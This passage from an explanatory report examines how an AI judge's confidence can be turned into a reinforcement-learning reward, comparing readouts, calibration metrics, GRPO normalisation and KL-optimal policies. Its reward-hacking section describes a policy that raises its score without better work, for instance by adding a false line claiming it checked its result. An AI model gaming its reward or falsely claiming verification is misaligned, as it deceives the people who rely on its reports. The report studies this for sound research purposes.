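# Which readout of an AI evaluator's belief should become the training reward

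## What does it mean to read out an evaluator's belief?

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes an answer to a prompt, some procedure gives the answer a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy and the score the reward. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual arrangement for language models, in which one prompt and one complete answer make up an episode and the reward applies to the answer as a whole. A solution with an error in its fourth line and a correct last line therefore gets a single reward that covers both lines.

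For some tasks, a short program can supply that number by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with an answer key, or by running code against tests. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) states that such checks don't work for the vast majority of real-world tasks. According to *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026), this is because an explanation or a recommendation rarely has one correct form, and its quality depends on several things at once, from factual accuracy to style. Such checks also don't work for mathematical proofs written in ordinary prose. For all these tasks, an evaluator has to read the answer and assess it.

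Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) originally got that assessment from people. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements about which of two answers is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Finally, they train the first model, called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. InstructGPT, an early and influential example, used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and about 31,000 to train the policy against it, according to Lambert.

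Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps this pipeline but replaces the human labellers with a language model. The method comes from Anthropic's work on Constitutional AI, in which a written list of principles guides the labelling model. Real Python's glossary entry *reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF)* also lists a shortcut called direct RLAIF, which drops the separate reward model and takes the reward straight from the labelling model. According to Lambert, language models only became reliable enough to judge other models' work with the GPT-4 generation.

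The evaluator is the model whose assessment becomes the reward. A language model used as an evaluator is called a judge when it is asked a question about the answer, such as whether it is correct. Developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and combine its marks into one score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that training then depends heavily on the judge's quality. Training also depends on the readout, the procedure that turns the evaluator's assessment into a number, and one evaluator allows several readouts. *LLM-as-a-Coach* points out that a judge may write a page of criticism, but standard reinforcement learning keeps only the final score, so two answers with equal scores are identical to the optimiser even if their criticisms differ.

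### One solution, four numbers

In a hypothetical example, a prompt asks how many positive integers below 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The policy writes half a page of working and arrives at 400. A judge has to assess the solution without an answer key.

The simplest readout is stated confidence. The prompt asks the judge how likely the solution is to be correct, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the judge writes, for example, "85 out of 100". A program extracts the 85 and divides it by 100 to get 0.85. The judge generates the 85 in the same way as any other text it writes.

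The second readout uses the probabilities a language model computes before choosing each token. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model generates text one token at a time, computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each position. The prompt now asks whether the solution is correct, Yes or No. At the position of the verdict, the judge assigns 0.873 to "Yes", 0.027 to "No", and the remaining 0.10 to irrelevant tokens. Dividing 0.873 by 0.90, the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", gives an answer-token probability of 0.97.

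To get the vote frequency, a program runs the judge eight times. In each run, the judge reasons about the solution and then gives a verdict. Because the sampling is random, the reasoning differs between runs. Six of the eight verdicts are favourable, so the readout is 0.75. This readout averages over different lines of reasoning. If the judge answered at once, with ordinary random sampling, the votes would only be a noisy estimate of the 0.97 above.

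The last readout, the reward-model head, requires an altered copy of the model. Developers add a small linear layer that takes the hidden state at the last token (the list of numbers that represents the text inside the network) and multiplies it by learned weights. The result is a score, here 2.3, which has no upper limit and so is not a probability. In the standard design, which Lambert sets out, the head learns from pairs of answers. For scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that people prefer the first answer to the second is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If a rival solution scores 1.3, the difference is 1.0 and the probability that people prefer the first solution is about 0.73. Adding 100 to every score would leave these probabilities unchanged, so a score of 2.3 alone doesn't show whether the solution is right. Some developers instead train the head on labels of "correct" and "incorrect",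 and then σ(2.3), about 0.91, estimates the probability that the solution is correct.

### What "belief" means here

The values 0.85, 0.97 and 0.75 can be read as three measurements of the judge's credence (its degree of belief) that the solution is right. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, concluded that researchers mean it literally when they attribute credences to such models. They also concluded that the existence of these credences is plausible but unproven, and that the usual techniques might fail to measure them even if they exist. These techniques are self-report, consistency across repeated trials and output probabilities, which correspond to the first three readouts above.

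Keeling and Street also considered a more modest interpretation, in which researchers elicit useful probabilities without making any claim about inner states. They rejected it as an account of what researchers intend, because many of those researchers want models to be honest about themselves. The modest interpretation is nearly enough for a training reward. The rest of this report uses "belief" as shorthand for whatever in the model predicts its verdicts, and judges a readout by how well it serves as a reward, whether or not the model has mental states.

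Even in this thin sense, there may be no single quantity behind the numbers. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) treat credence as a latent quantity that nobody can read from a model's weights, and they state what each method of estimating it assumes. Stated confidence and answer-token probability both assume that the model can assess its own knowledge accurately. Sampling assumes that variation between outputs reflects uncertainty about the world, although the variation comes from the random choice of tokens. If a judge is sampled eight times and makes the same algebraic mistake each time, its verdicts will all match despite the error.

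Experiments give little support to the idea that different readouts of a model's belief measure one quantity. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared three signals in five small Qwen2.5 models that answered factual and mathematical questions: stated confidence, agreement among ten sampled answers, and a probe, which is a small classifier trained on the hidden states of a frozen model. Stated confidence had almost no correlation with the other two (0.086 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking), while agreement and the probe matched moderately well in most tests. Stated confidence also varied with how the model was asked for it. Scores from 0 to 100 had a correlation of only 0.126 with the same model's choice among five verbal labels running from "certain" to "no idea". *Distilling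 Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites some evidence from inside the networks. It reports that Miao and Ungar found the signals for calibration and stated confidence along perpendicular directions in a model's hidden state, so one can change without the other changing.

In these experiments, models rated their own answers. The correlations may well be higher or lower for a judge, which rates someone else's answers, but each readout still needs to be tested separately.

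### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination both matter in such a test. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made standard the definition under which 80 of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Discrimination is how reliably a readout ranks right answers above wrong ones.

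Suppose a mathematician checks ten of the policy's answers and finds six right and four wrong. One readout, the two-level readout, had given five of the answers 0.8 and the other five 0.4. Four of the first five (80%) and two of the other five (40%) are right, so the calibration is perfect. The discrimination is mediocre, because one wrong answer got the higher score and two right answers got the lower one.

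The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the answers into bins by score, takes the gap between average score and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in bin) × |accuracy in bin − average score in bin|

Both gaps are zero for the two-level readout, so its ECE is also zero. The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between each answer's score and its outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. In the upper group, scored 0.8, the four right answers contribute 0.04 each and the wrong one contributes 0.64. In the lower group, scored 0.4, the two right answers contribute 0.36 each and the three wrong ones 0.16 each. The total over the ten answers is 2.0, so the Brier score is 0.20.

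AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right and four wrong answers form 24 pairs. The two-level readout orders 12 of them correctly and ties on 10, which count as 5, so its AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

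Two other readouts of the same ten answers show how far the properties can come apart.

| Readout | Scores | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level | 0.8 for five answers (four right), 0.4 for five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Constant | 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Inflated | 0.95 for the six right answers, 0.85 for the four wrong ones | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

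The constant readout is perfectly calibrated because it always gives 0.6 and 60% of the answers are right, but it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Matta and colleagues use the same construction to argue that calibration alone is an inadequate standard. The inflated readout ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but it gives the wrong answers 0.85, which accounts for 0.34 of its ECE of 0.37. The Brier score combines calibration and ranking, and here the inflated readout has the worst Brier score despite its perfect ranking.

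The inflated readout is easier to repair than the constant one. With some labelled answers, a developer could map 0.95 to 1 and 0.85 to 0, which would make it flawless. Guo and colleagues describe several standard methods for fitting such a map, including isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. No map can repair the constant readout, because any map would give its ten equal scores the same new value.

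Real data show a similar contrast. On 842 questions with all three signals available, Ghosh and colleagues found an ECE of 0.037 for stated confidence and 0.070 for agreement among sampled answers, which seems to favour stated confidence. But the stated confidence scores clustered near the overall rate of correct answers, much like the constant readout. Agreement separated right answers from wrong ones about twice as well by their measure, and it had the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. Which readout looks better can therefore depend on the metric. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that this is also true when stated confidence is compared with token probabilities, a comparison on which earlier studies had reached opposite conclusions.

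### Proper scoring rules

The Brier score can also be used to train the evaluator. Suppose a forecaster thinks an answer is right with probability q and reports p. The expected Brier penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero only when p equals q. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well.

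Plausible rules can fail this test. If the penalty is the absolute difference between report and outcome, a forecaster with q = 0.7 expects to lose 0.42 by reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 by reporting 1. An evaluator trained on that penalty would learn to exaggerate its scores toward the ends of the scale.

A strictly proper rule does not guarantee calibration in practice. Developers commonly train classifiers with the logarithmic loss, which is strictly proper, yet Guo and colleagues found modern networks overconfident. During part of one image classifier's training, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the network's probabilities got worse, as measured by logarithmic loss on test data. A strictly proper rule also needs a known outcome to score against, so it works only for answers that someone has checked.

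### Reward hacking

A proper scoring rule gives the evaluator an incentive to be accurate, but the policy gains whenever the readout goes up, whether or not the higher number is accurate. Lambert accordingly describes the reward in RLHF as a proxy. Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises its reward without doing the intended task better. A common way to limit this is to subtract a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence penalty, which grows as the policy's outputs drift from those of the model it started as. The penalty slows both harmful and useful changes.

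Good calibration at the start of training is no protection either. As Matta and colleagues stress, calibration is a property of a readout on a particular set of questions and answers, and training changes the answers. In the two-level example, where the ECE is zero, suppose the answers in the upper group all end with a line in which the policy claims to have checked its result. The policy learns to add that line to every answer. All ten answers now score 0.8, but still only six are right. The average reward has risen from 0.6 to 0.8, the ECE has risen from 0 to 0.2, and the AUROC has dropped to 0.5, although the evaluator has not changed. Measurements meant to predict how a readout will behave as a reward therefore have to be on-policy, meaning taken on the answers the policy produces while it trains.

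## Which properties of the number affect training?

Before a score can change the policy, the training algorithm compares it with other scores, and this comparison discards part of the information in the number. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the policy writes a group of G answers to the same prompt and the evaluator scores each one. The algorithm then turns each score rᵢ into an advantage:

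Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

Here m is the mean of the group's scores and s is their standard deviation. Every token of an answer gets that answer's advantage. The algorithm makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division by s, so that Aᵢ = rᵢ − m.

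If a judge is too generous by the same amount c on every answer to a prompt, the mean also rises by c, so (rᵢ + c) − (m + c) = rᵢ − m. The standard deviation s stays the same too, so the update doesn't change. The arbitrary constant in a reward-model head's scores therefore doesn't affect the update, and neither does any miscalibration that shifts the scores of all the answers to a prompt equally. Multiplying every score by 10 makes the advantages 10 times larger in Dr. GRPO but leaves them unchanged in standard GRPO, which divides by s, because s also grows by a factor of 10.

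If all the scores in a group are equal, every rᵢ − m is zero and the group contributes no gradient, whether the scores are all 0.1 or all 0.9. This happens often when the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of G answers is all right or all wrong with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applied this formula to 215,608 maths problems with known solve rates and found that 44% of groups of eight would have equal scores. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) found 57% in an actual training run. A graded readout can break these ties, which helps if it ranks eight wrong answers by how close they came. But it can also give different scores to eight equally good answers.

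### The same ranking, four updates

Suppose the policy writes four solutions to the earlier counting problem. A and B reach the right answer, 400, and C and D are wrong. B is the solution from before, with its four scores unchanged. The other scores are invented so that every readout ranks the solutions in the order A, B, C, D.

| Readout | Scores of A, B, C, D | Advantages without division | Advantages with division |
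|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.65 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.00, −0.15 | 1.07, 0.53, 0.00, −1.60 |
| Answer-token probability | 0.99, 0.97, 0.30, 0.02 | 0.42, 0.40, −0.27, −0.55 | 1.00, 0.95, −0.64, −1.30 |
| Vote frequency | 1.00, 0.75, 0.25, 0.00 | 0.50, 0.25, −0.25, −0.50 | 1.26, 0.63, −0.63, −1.26 |
| Reward-model head | 5.3, 2.3, 1.3, −0.9 | 3.3, 0.3, −0.7, −2.9 | 1.48, 0.13, −0.31, −1.30 |

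All four readouts have a perfect AUROC on this group, but they train the policy differently. Without division, the head's advantages are about 24 times as spread out as those from stated confidence, so a learning rate that suits one could be far too high or too low for the other. Division removes the difference in scale but keeps the relative spacing. Under stated confidence, the wrong solution C scores exactly the mean, so the policy learns nothing from it, while the other three readouts discourage it. The right solution B gets an advantage of 0.95 from the answer-token probability but only 0.13 from the head, because the head's very high score for A pulls up the mean.

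These differences would disappear with only two answers per group. As *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, division then keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards, so the better answer gets +1 and the worse one gets −1, whatever the readout.

### When scores bunch together

Now suppose the policy has improved, all four of its solutions are right, and the judge scores them 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.97. Without division by the standard deviation, the largest advantage in magnitude is −0.0075, and the group hardly changes the policy. With division, the advantages are 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73. A group with three right answers and one wrong one, scored 1, 1, 1 and 0, would get the same advantages. If the gap of 0.01 is noise, division makes the policy train on it as strongly as on a real difference between right and wrong answers.

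Saturation can be common. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) describes a run with rubric scores in which every answer in about 75% of groups scored at least 0.8. High scores are not a problem as long as the differences within a group still carry information.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, with the division, the error in a prompt's gradient estimate has a lower bound that is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved training with noisy scores of the kind a reward-model head produces. The division made little difference for maths problems with exact 0/1 rewards.

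Vote frequencies can have a version of this problem. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to recommend films and other items. One of the rewards they tried was the share of human responders who had named an item. If one list in a group scores 1/40 and the others score zero, division gives that list the same advantage as if it had scored 40/40. One run with this reward diverged, while another that also controlled the length of the lists trained normally. Li and colleagues describe the 40-fold amplification as a worst case.

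Division also changes how much each prompt counts. For 0/1 rewards, Bay and Yearick prove that the size of a group's update is proportional to s with division and to s² without it. A group of eight with one right answer has s = 0.33, and an evenly split group has s = 0.5. The first group therefore gets 66% of the second's weight with division and 44% without it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* regards the extra weight on very easy and very hard questions as a bias. The extra weight can also be useful if the developer cares about hard questions.

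A different problem arises when the model in training has to state probabilities itself, as an evaluator does when developers train it with GRPO. Suppose a group of forecasts of one event are all close to p, and the reward is the negative Brier penalty. If the event happens, the reward rises with the forecast at a rate of 2(1 − p). If it doesn't, the reward falls at a rate of 2p. These unequal rates make honest reporting optimal. Dividing by s cancels the difference, so the upward and downward pushes are equal in size. For an event with a 70% chance, seven pushes out of ten go upward, and the forecasts drift towards 1. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air to forecast events and found that the division made its forecasts too extreme. Their Brier and logarithmic scores got worse, while the accuracy of the top choice stayed about the same.

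### What the policy converges to

Advantages describe a single step. Where the steps lead depends on the KL penalty as well. Let π be the policy and π_ref the reference policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. With a penalty of strength β, training maximises

(average reward under π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the policy that achieves the maximum for a prompt:

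π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities of all answers y sum to 1. Using the formula for π*, the objective can be rewritten as β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at π = π*. Adding a constant to every reward again has no effect on π*, because Z absorbs it. The difference between two rewards does matter, because it multiplies the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by exp((r₁ − r₂)/β).

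A developer can use a probability p, its logarithm log p, or its log-odds, logit p = log(p/(1 − p)), as the reward. All three rank answers identically. Suppose the reference policy writes solutions A to D with probability 25% each, the scores are the answer-token probabilities above, and β = 1.

| Reward | Factor on the reference probability | Final shares of A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| p | exp(p) | 35%, 34%, 18%, 13% |
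| log p | p | 43%, 43%, 13%, 1% |
| logit p | p/(1 − p) | 75%, 25%, 0.3%, 0.02% |

With r = p, training can raise one answer's probability relative to another's by at most a factor of e, about 2.7. With r = logit p, the policy comes to prefer A to B by three to one, although the judge was almost certain that both were right. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) give a more extreme example in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies an answer's relative probability by about 10 under logit p but by only 1.01 under log p. They doubt that a learned evaluator can reliably tell two such answers apart.

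Training on log p, the middle row of the table, amounts to conditioning the reference policy on the evaluator's approval when β = 1. Suppose the reference policy writes an answer y, the evaluator approves it with probability p(y), and a program discards the answers it doesn't approve. By Bayes' rule, the remaining answers have probabilities proportional to π_ref(y) · p(y), which is the optimum for r = log p at β = 1. For other values of β, the factor p becomes p^(1/β). At β = 0.1 it is p^10, the probability that the evaluator approves an answer in ten independent trials in a row.

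Calibration can matter here even when the ranking is correct. If p is the true probability that an answer is right, given what the evaluator can detect, then conditioning on approval is the same as conditioning on correctness. If the evaluator wrongly gives C 0.60 instead of 0.30, the ranking is unchanged, but C's share in the middle row rises from 13% to 23%. Halving the scores of all four answers would not change the shares, because it adds the same constant, log ½, to each log score. So only errors that differ between answers to the same prompt matter.

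The gaps between scores also affect the optimum only if β is large enough for several answers to keep an appreciable share of the probability. DeepSeekMath used β = 0.04. With r = p, that value would favour A over C by a factor of about 30 million, but over B by only 1.65. Agnihotri and Kapoor used 0.001, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* drops the penalty for rewards from answer checkers. As β approaches zero, Korbak and colleagues' optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, so every order-preserving transform has the same optimum. Real runs usually stop well before reaching it, so the gaps still determine which answers gain probability first. Dividing by s complicates the theory further, because it in effect gives each prompt its own β.

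Calibrated probabilities are also useful when a reward has several parts. Wang and colleagues compare a response that has a 0.9 chance of being good on each of two criteria with one that has chances of 0.45 and 0.99. The two responses have the same total log-odds, so the second response's high score hides its low one. The sum of log p is higher for the first response, because the product of its probabilities is 1.8 times as large (0.81 against 0.45). This sum is the log-probability that a response meets both criteria, if the two judgements are independent.

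The logarithm also has drawbacks. It is undefined at zero, which is D's vote frequency, and it is very sensitive to low scores. In the group above, log p for the answer-token readout is −0.01, −0.03, −1.20 and −3.91. D's −3.91 pulls the mean down to −1.29, so the wrong solution C, at −1.20, gets a small positive advantage.

When a reward-model head is trained on pairs, the differences between its scores are log-odds of preference, so using its raw score as the reward resembles the logit row of the table. Taking log σ(r) instead would make the result depend on a constant for each prompt that training on pairs leaves arbitrary. Wang and colleagues remove this constant by subtracting the score of a reference answer, which makes the reward log σ(r − r_ref). For helpfulness, they set r_ref to an estimate of the 85th percentile of scores for the untrained policy's answers. In experiments with a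 small PaLM 2 model, this transform gave better results than the raw score, both for single criteria and for helpfulness and harmlessness together.

### Platt scaling

Platt scaling, like isotonic regression, corrects badly calibrated probabilities by fitting a map to labelled answers, but it has only two parameters:

p′ = σ(a · logit p + b)

A value of a below 1 pulls extreme scores towards the middle, and a negative b makes the evaluator stricter overall.

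Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted the correction on 1,024 labelled answers to maths problems. They obtained a = 0.718 and b = −0.799 for the answer-token probabilities of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen judge. These values would change the probabilities in the example from 0.99, 0.97, 0.30 and 0.02 to 0.92, 0.85, 0.20 and 0.03. The order stays the same, as it does whenever a is positive, but the gap between A and B grows from 0.02 to 0.08.

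Platt scaling can repair general overconfidence or general leniency, and it can spread out scores that have bunched near 1 if they still differ. It can't correct a wrong ranking. It also can't remove a bias that affects only some answers, such as a preference for long ones, because it gives answers with the same original score the same adjusted score.

Whether the correction affects training depends on the transform. If the reward is logit p, Platt scaling changes it to a · logit p + b. Subtracting the mean cancels b, and in standard GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation cancels a, so the correction has no effect. Agnihotri and Kapoor used the corrected probability itself as the reward and left out the division, so the gaps between calibrated rewards did affect the policy's training.

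The fitted parameters may not suit other questions. Agnihotri and Kapoor's evaluator, a trained readout on a model of the same size, was slightly too cautious during training on ordinary maths problems. But on problems the policy mostly failed, it gave an average probability of 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were right. It still ranked answers well there, with an AUROC of 0.89. Agnihotri and Kapoor expect about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems would fix the calibration, but they had not tried this. Their results come from one training run per reward, and their company makes the evaluator.

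### Why accuracy alone predicts training poorly

A reward model with perfect accuracy can still be arbitrarily slow to train with, if it gives nearly the same score to all the answers that the policy is likely to write. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows this using reward variance, the variance of the scores that an evaluator gives to a particular policy's answers to a prompt. When reward variance is low, the gradient is small and stays small. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum time tenfold. Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks correctly, which does not measure reward variance.

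Their main experiment trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They used a strong existing reward model as the ground truth and trained five imperfect reward models to imitate it. They also made a compressed version of the ground truth that kept every ranking but reduced the gaps between scores. They normalised all the rewards to a common scale. The compressed version had an accuracy of 1.00 and a variance of 0.111, while the imperfect models had accuracies of 0.59 to 0.66 on the policy's answers and variances of 0.31 to 0.63. True reward rose more slowly with the compressed version than with less accurate models. Across all the rewards, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. A combination of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

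This result does not justify spreading scores at random. In a second experiment, the public reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but not the largest rise in true reward, because it was inaccurate. Razin and colleagues also found that imperfect rewards work best early in training, and that true reward may fall later through reward hacking. Their main runs used an algorithm that subtracts a baseline without dividing by s. Dividing by s would restore at least some of the lost gaps, along with any noise in them. The variance result counts against using stated confidence as the readout when it clusters around one value, as Ghosh and colleagues observed in small Qwen models, even if the few remaining differences are in the right order.

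Accuracy also treats all ranking errors as equally bad. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some errors are harmless, for example when the policy almost never writes the misjudged answer, and that others help. If a mediocre answer is much more likely than an excellent one, the policy may move towards the mediocre answer and stay there for a long time, so scoring the mediocre answer too low can speed up learning. Versions of accuracy that account for these differences usually predicted RLHF results better, although the correlation was sometimes still weak.

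Other experiments also show that an evaluator's benchmark accuracy can be a poor guide to how well it trains a policy. *R-Align* (2026) compared two language-model evaluators with similar accuracy by training the same Qwen3-8B policy with each. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other collapsed on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a reward model with a better benchmark score did not always produce a better policy, and that its vulnerability to hacking mattered more. Answers grew longer during training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, but their length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

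Some benchmarks predict training results better than others. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models in GRPO training. Accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60%. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its accuracy scores strongly predicted success in best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of several answers. Best-of-n sampling depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers, and it doesn't change the policy's weights. In RLHF, the results also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same family of models.

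## Can the evaluator simply be asked how confident it is?

Stated confidence is the only readout that needs nothing beyond a single written reply. The prompts for it differ in scale and wording. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) compares scores from 0 to 1 with scores from 0 to 100, and compares asking how confident the judge is with asking how likely its judgement is to be correct. The judge writes its score between tags so that a program can find it. In *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025), the evaluator first reasons in writing, then rates two answers at once from 0 to 10.

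Many prompts ask the judge for a verdict and its confidence in that verdict, so the program that extracts the number has to read the verdict too. If the judge replies "incorrect, 90", the probability that the policy's answer is right is 0.10. A program that extracted only the 90 would give a high reward to an answer the judge had rejected. Developers also have to decide what to do when the reply contains no number, since a reward of zero would penalize the policy for the judge's mistake.

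Stated confidence is attractive partly because it works through any API. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that users and downstream software see only the generated text, not the token probabilities. One reply also takes less compute than eight votes. If the judge reasons before it gives a number, the number can reflect an error the judge found while reasoning.

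Experiments on stated confidence cover two cases. In self-rating, a model states its confidence in its own answer, and developers who train it base the reward on how well that number matches the known outcome. In evaluation, a judge states its confidence in the policy's answer, and that number becomes the policy's reward. Most of the training experiments are on self-rating.

### Overconfidence and clustering

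The largest test of judges here is by Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They gave 14 models the 350 answer pairs of JudgeBench, each with one correct answer and one subtly wrong one. The judge had to pick the better answer and state a confidence from 0 to 100. The prompt put the explanation after the number, so the explanation could not inform it, although reasoning models may think before they reply. Six of the results were:

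| Judge | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 77.4% | 11.8 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0 | 82.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4 | 89.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3 | 89.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.0% | 47.4 | 89.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 74.2 | 94.5 |

If a judge is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its expected calibration error (ECE), here in percentage points. That sum is between 82 and 95 for 13 of the 14 judges, although their accuracies range from 20% to 77%. So the judges probably stated similar confidence regardless of their accuracy, and the better judges had a lower ECE mainly because they were right more often. Llama-3.3-70B gave 43% of its verdicts within ten points of either end of the scale, and only 54% of those were right. Accuracies far below 50% are odd for a choice between two answers,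 so malformed replies or something else besides poor judgement may have affected the weakest results. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The other readouts did not fix this overconfidence. Tian and colleagues also measured vote frequency over ten runs for all 14 judges and answer-token probability for eight of them. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than vote frequency for nine of the 14, and than answer-token probability for six of the eight. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar 2023 finding by Katherine Tian and colleagues that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in RLHF-trained models.

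Matta and colleagues found a different ordering for self-rating. Their main model, a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters, answered each of 1,500 questions about obscure facts from SimpleQA 16 times. They compared three measures of its confidence in each answer: the probability it stated in a follow-up message, the normalised probability of "True" when it was asked to verify the answer, and the share of the 16 answers with the same meaning. Their calibration measure resembles ECE but takes the square root of the average squared gap.

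| Readout | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.778 | 0.559 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.700 | 0.596 |
| Agreement among 16 answers | 0.251 | 0.825 |

Both stated confidence and the probability of "True" clustered near certainty. The confidences in mutually exclusive answers to one question should add up to 1, but the sums of the stated confidences differed from 1 by 5.06 on average, because the model assigned near-certain confidence to several incompatible answers. A judge that did this in GRPO would give nearly the same reward to every answer in a group, even if at most one could be right.

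Even where the scores vary, models use few of the available values. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites work by Xiong and colleagues, who found that stated confidences mostly fell between 80% and 100% and were mostly multiples of 5. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the effect of such rounding on quality scores. A GPT-5 judge gave scores from 0 to 100 to four responses for each of 5,000 chat prompts. It used only about 20 different values, and 66.5% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt were tied. Picking the highest-scoring response achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given.

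The judge could often distinguish responses that it had scored equally. When Landesberg showed it 7,000 pairs side by side, the share of ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. Among the pairs that had tied on scores even though one response was better according to the reference labels, the judge's direct choices were right 78.5% of the time. Much of the information missing from the scores was therefore lost when the judge gave a round number.

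*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) uses the probabilities of the digits to recover some of the differences between answers that receive the same score. Suppose a judge writes "95", but for the first digit it gave "9" a probability of 0.6 and "8" a probability of 0.4. If the second digit is certain to be 5, the expected score is 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 85 = 91. Another answer that also received a 95 can have a different expected score. This correction requires token probabilities, which some APIs don't provide.

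Changing the prompt can also help. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on trivia questions. Its ECE was 0.35 when it simply rated its own answer, 0.31 when it reasoned first and 0.16 when it listed several candidate answers with their probabilities. Listing candidates does not always help. *Hearsay or Fact?* reports that in an earlier test on GPT-4, listing them lowered ECE on two benchmarks and raised it on a third.

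### Training a model to state its confidence honestly

Developers who know which answers are right can train a model to state better numbers. Damani and colleagues did this for self-rating. Their policy writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and then a confidence p between 0 and 1. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses the reward

R = C − (p − C)²

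where C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With p = 0.7, a right answer earns 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 and a wrong one earns −0.49. If the answer is right with probability q, the expected squared error is the Brier penalty from before, q(1 − q) + (p − q)², so the expected reward is

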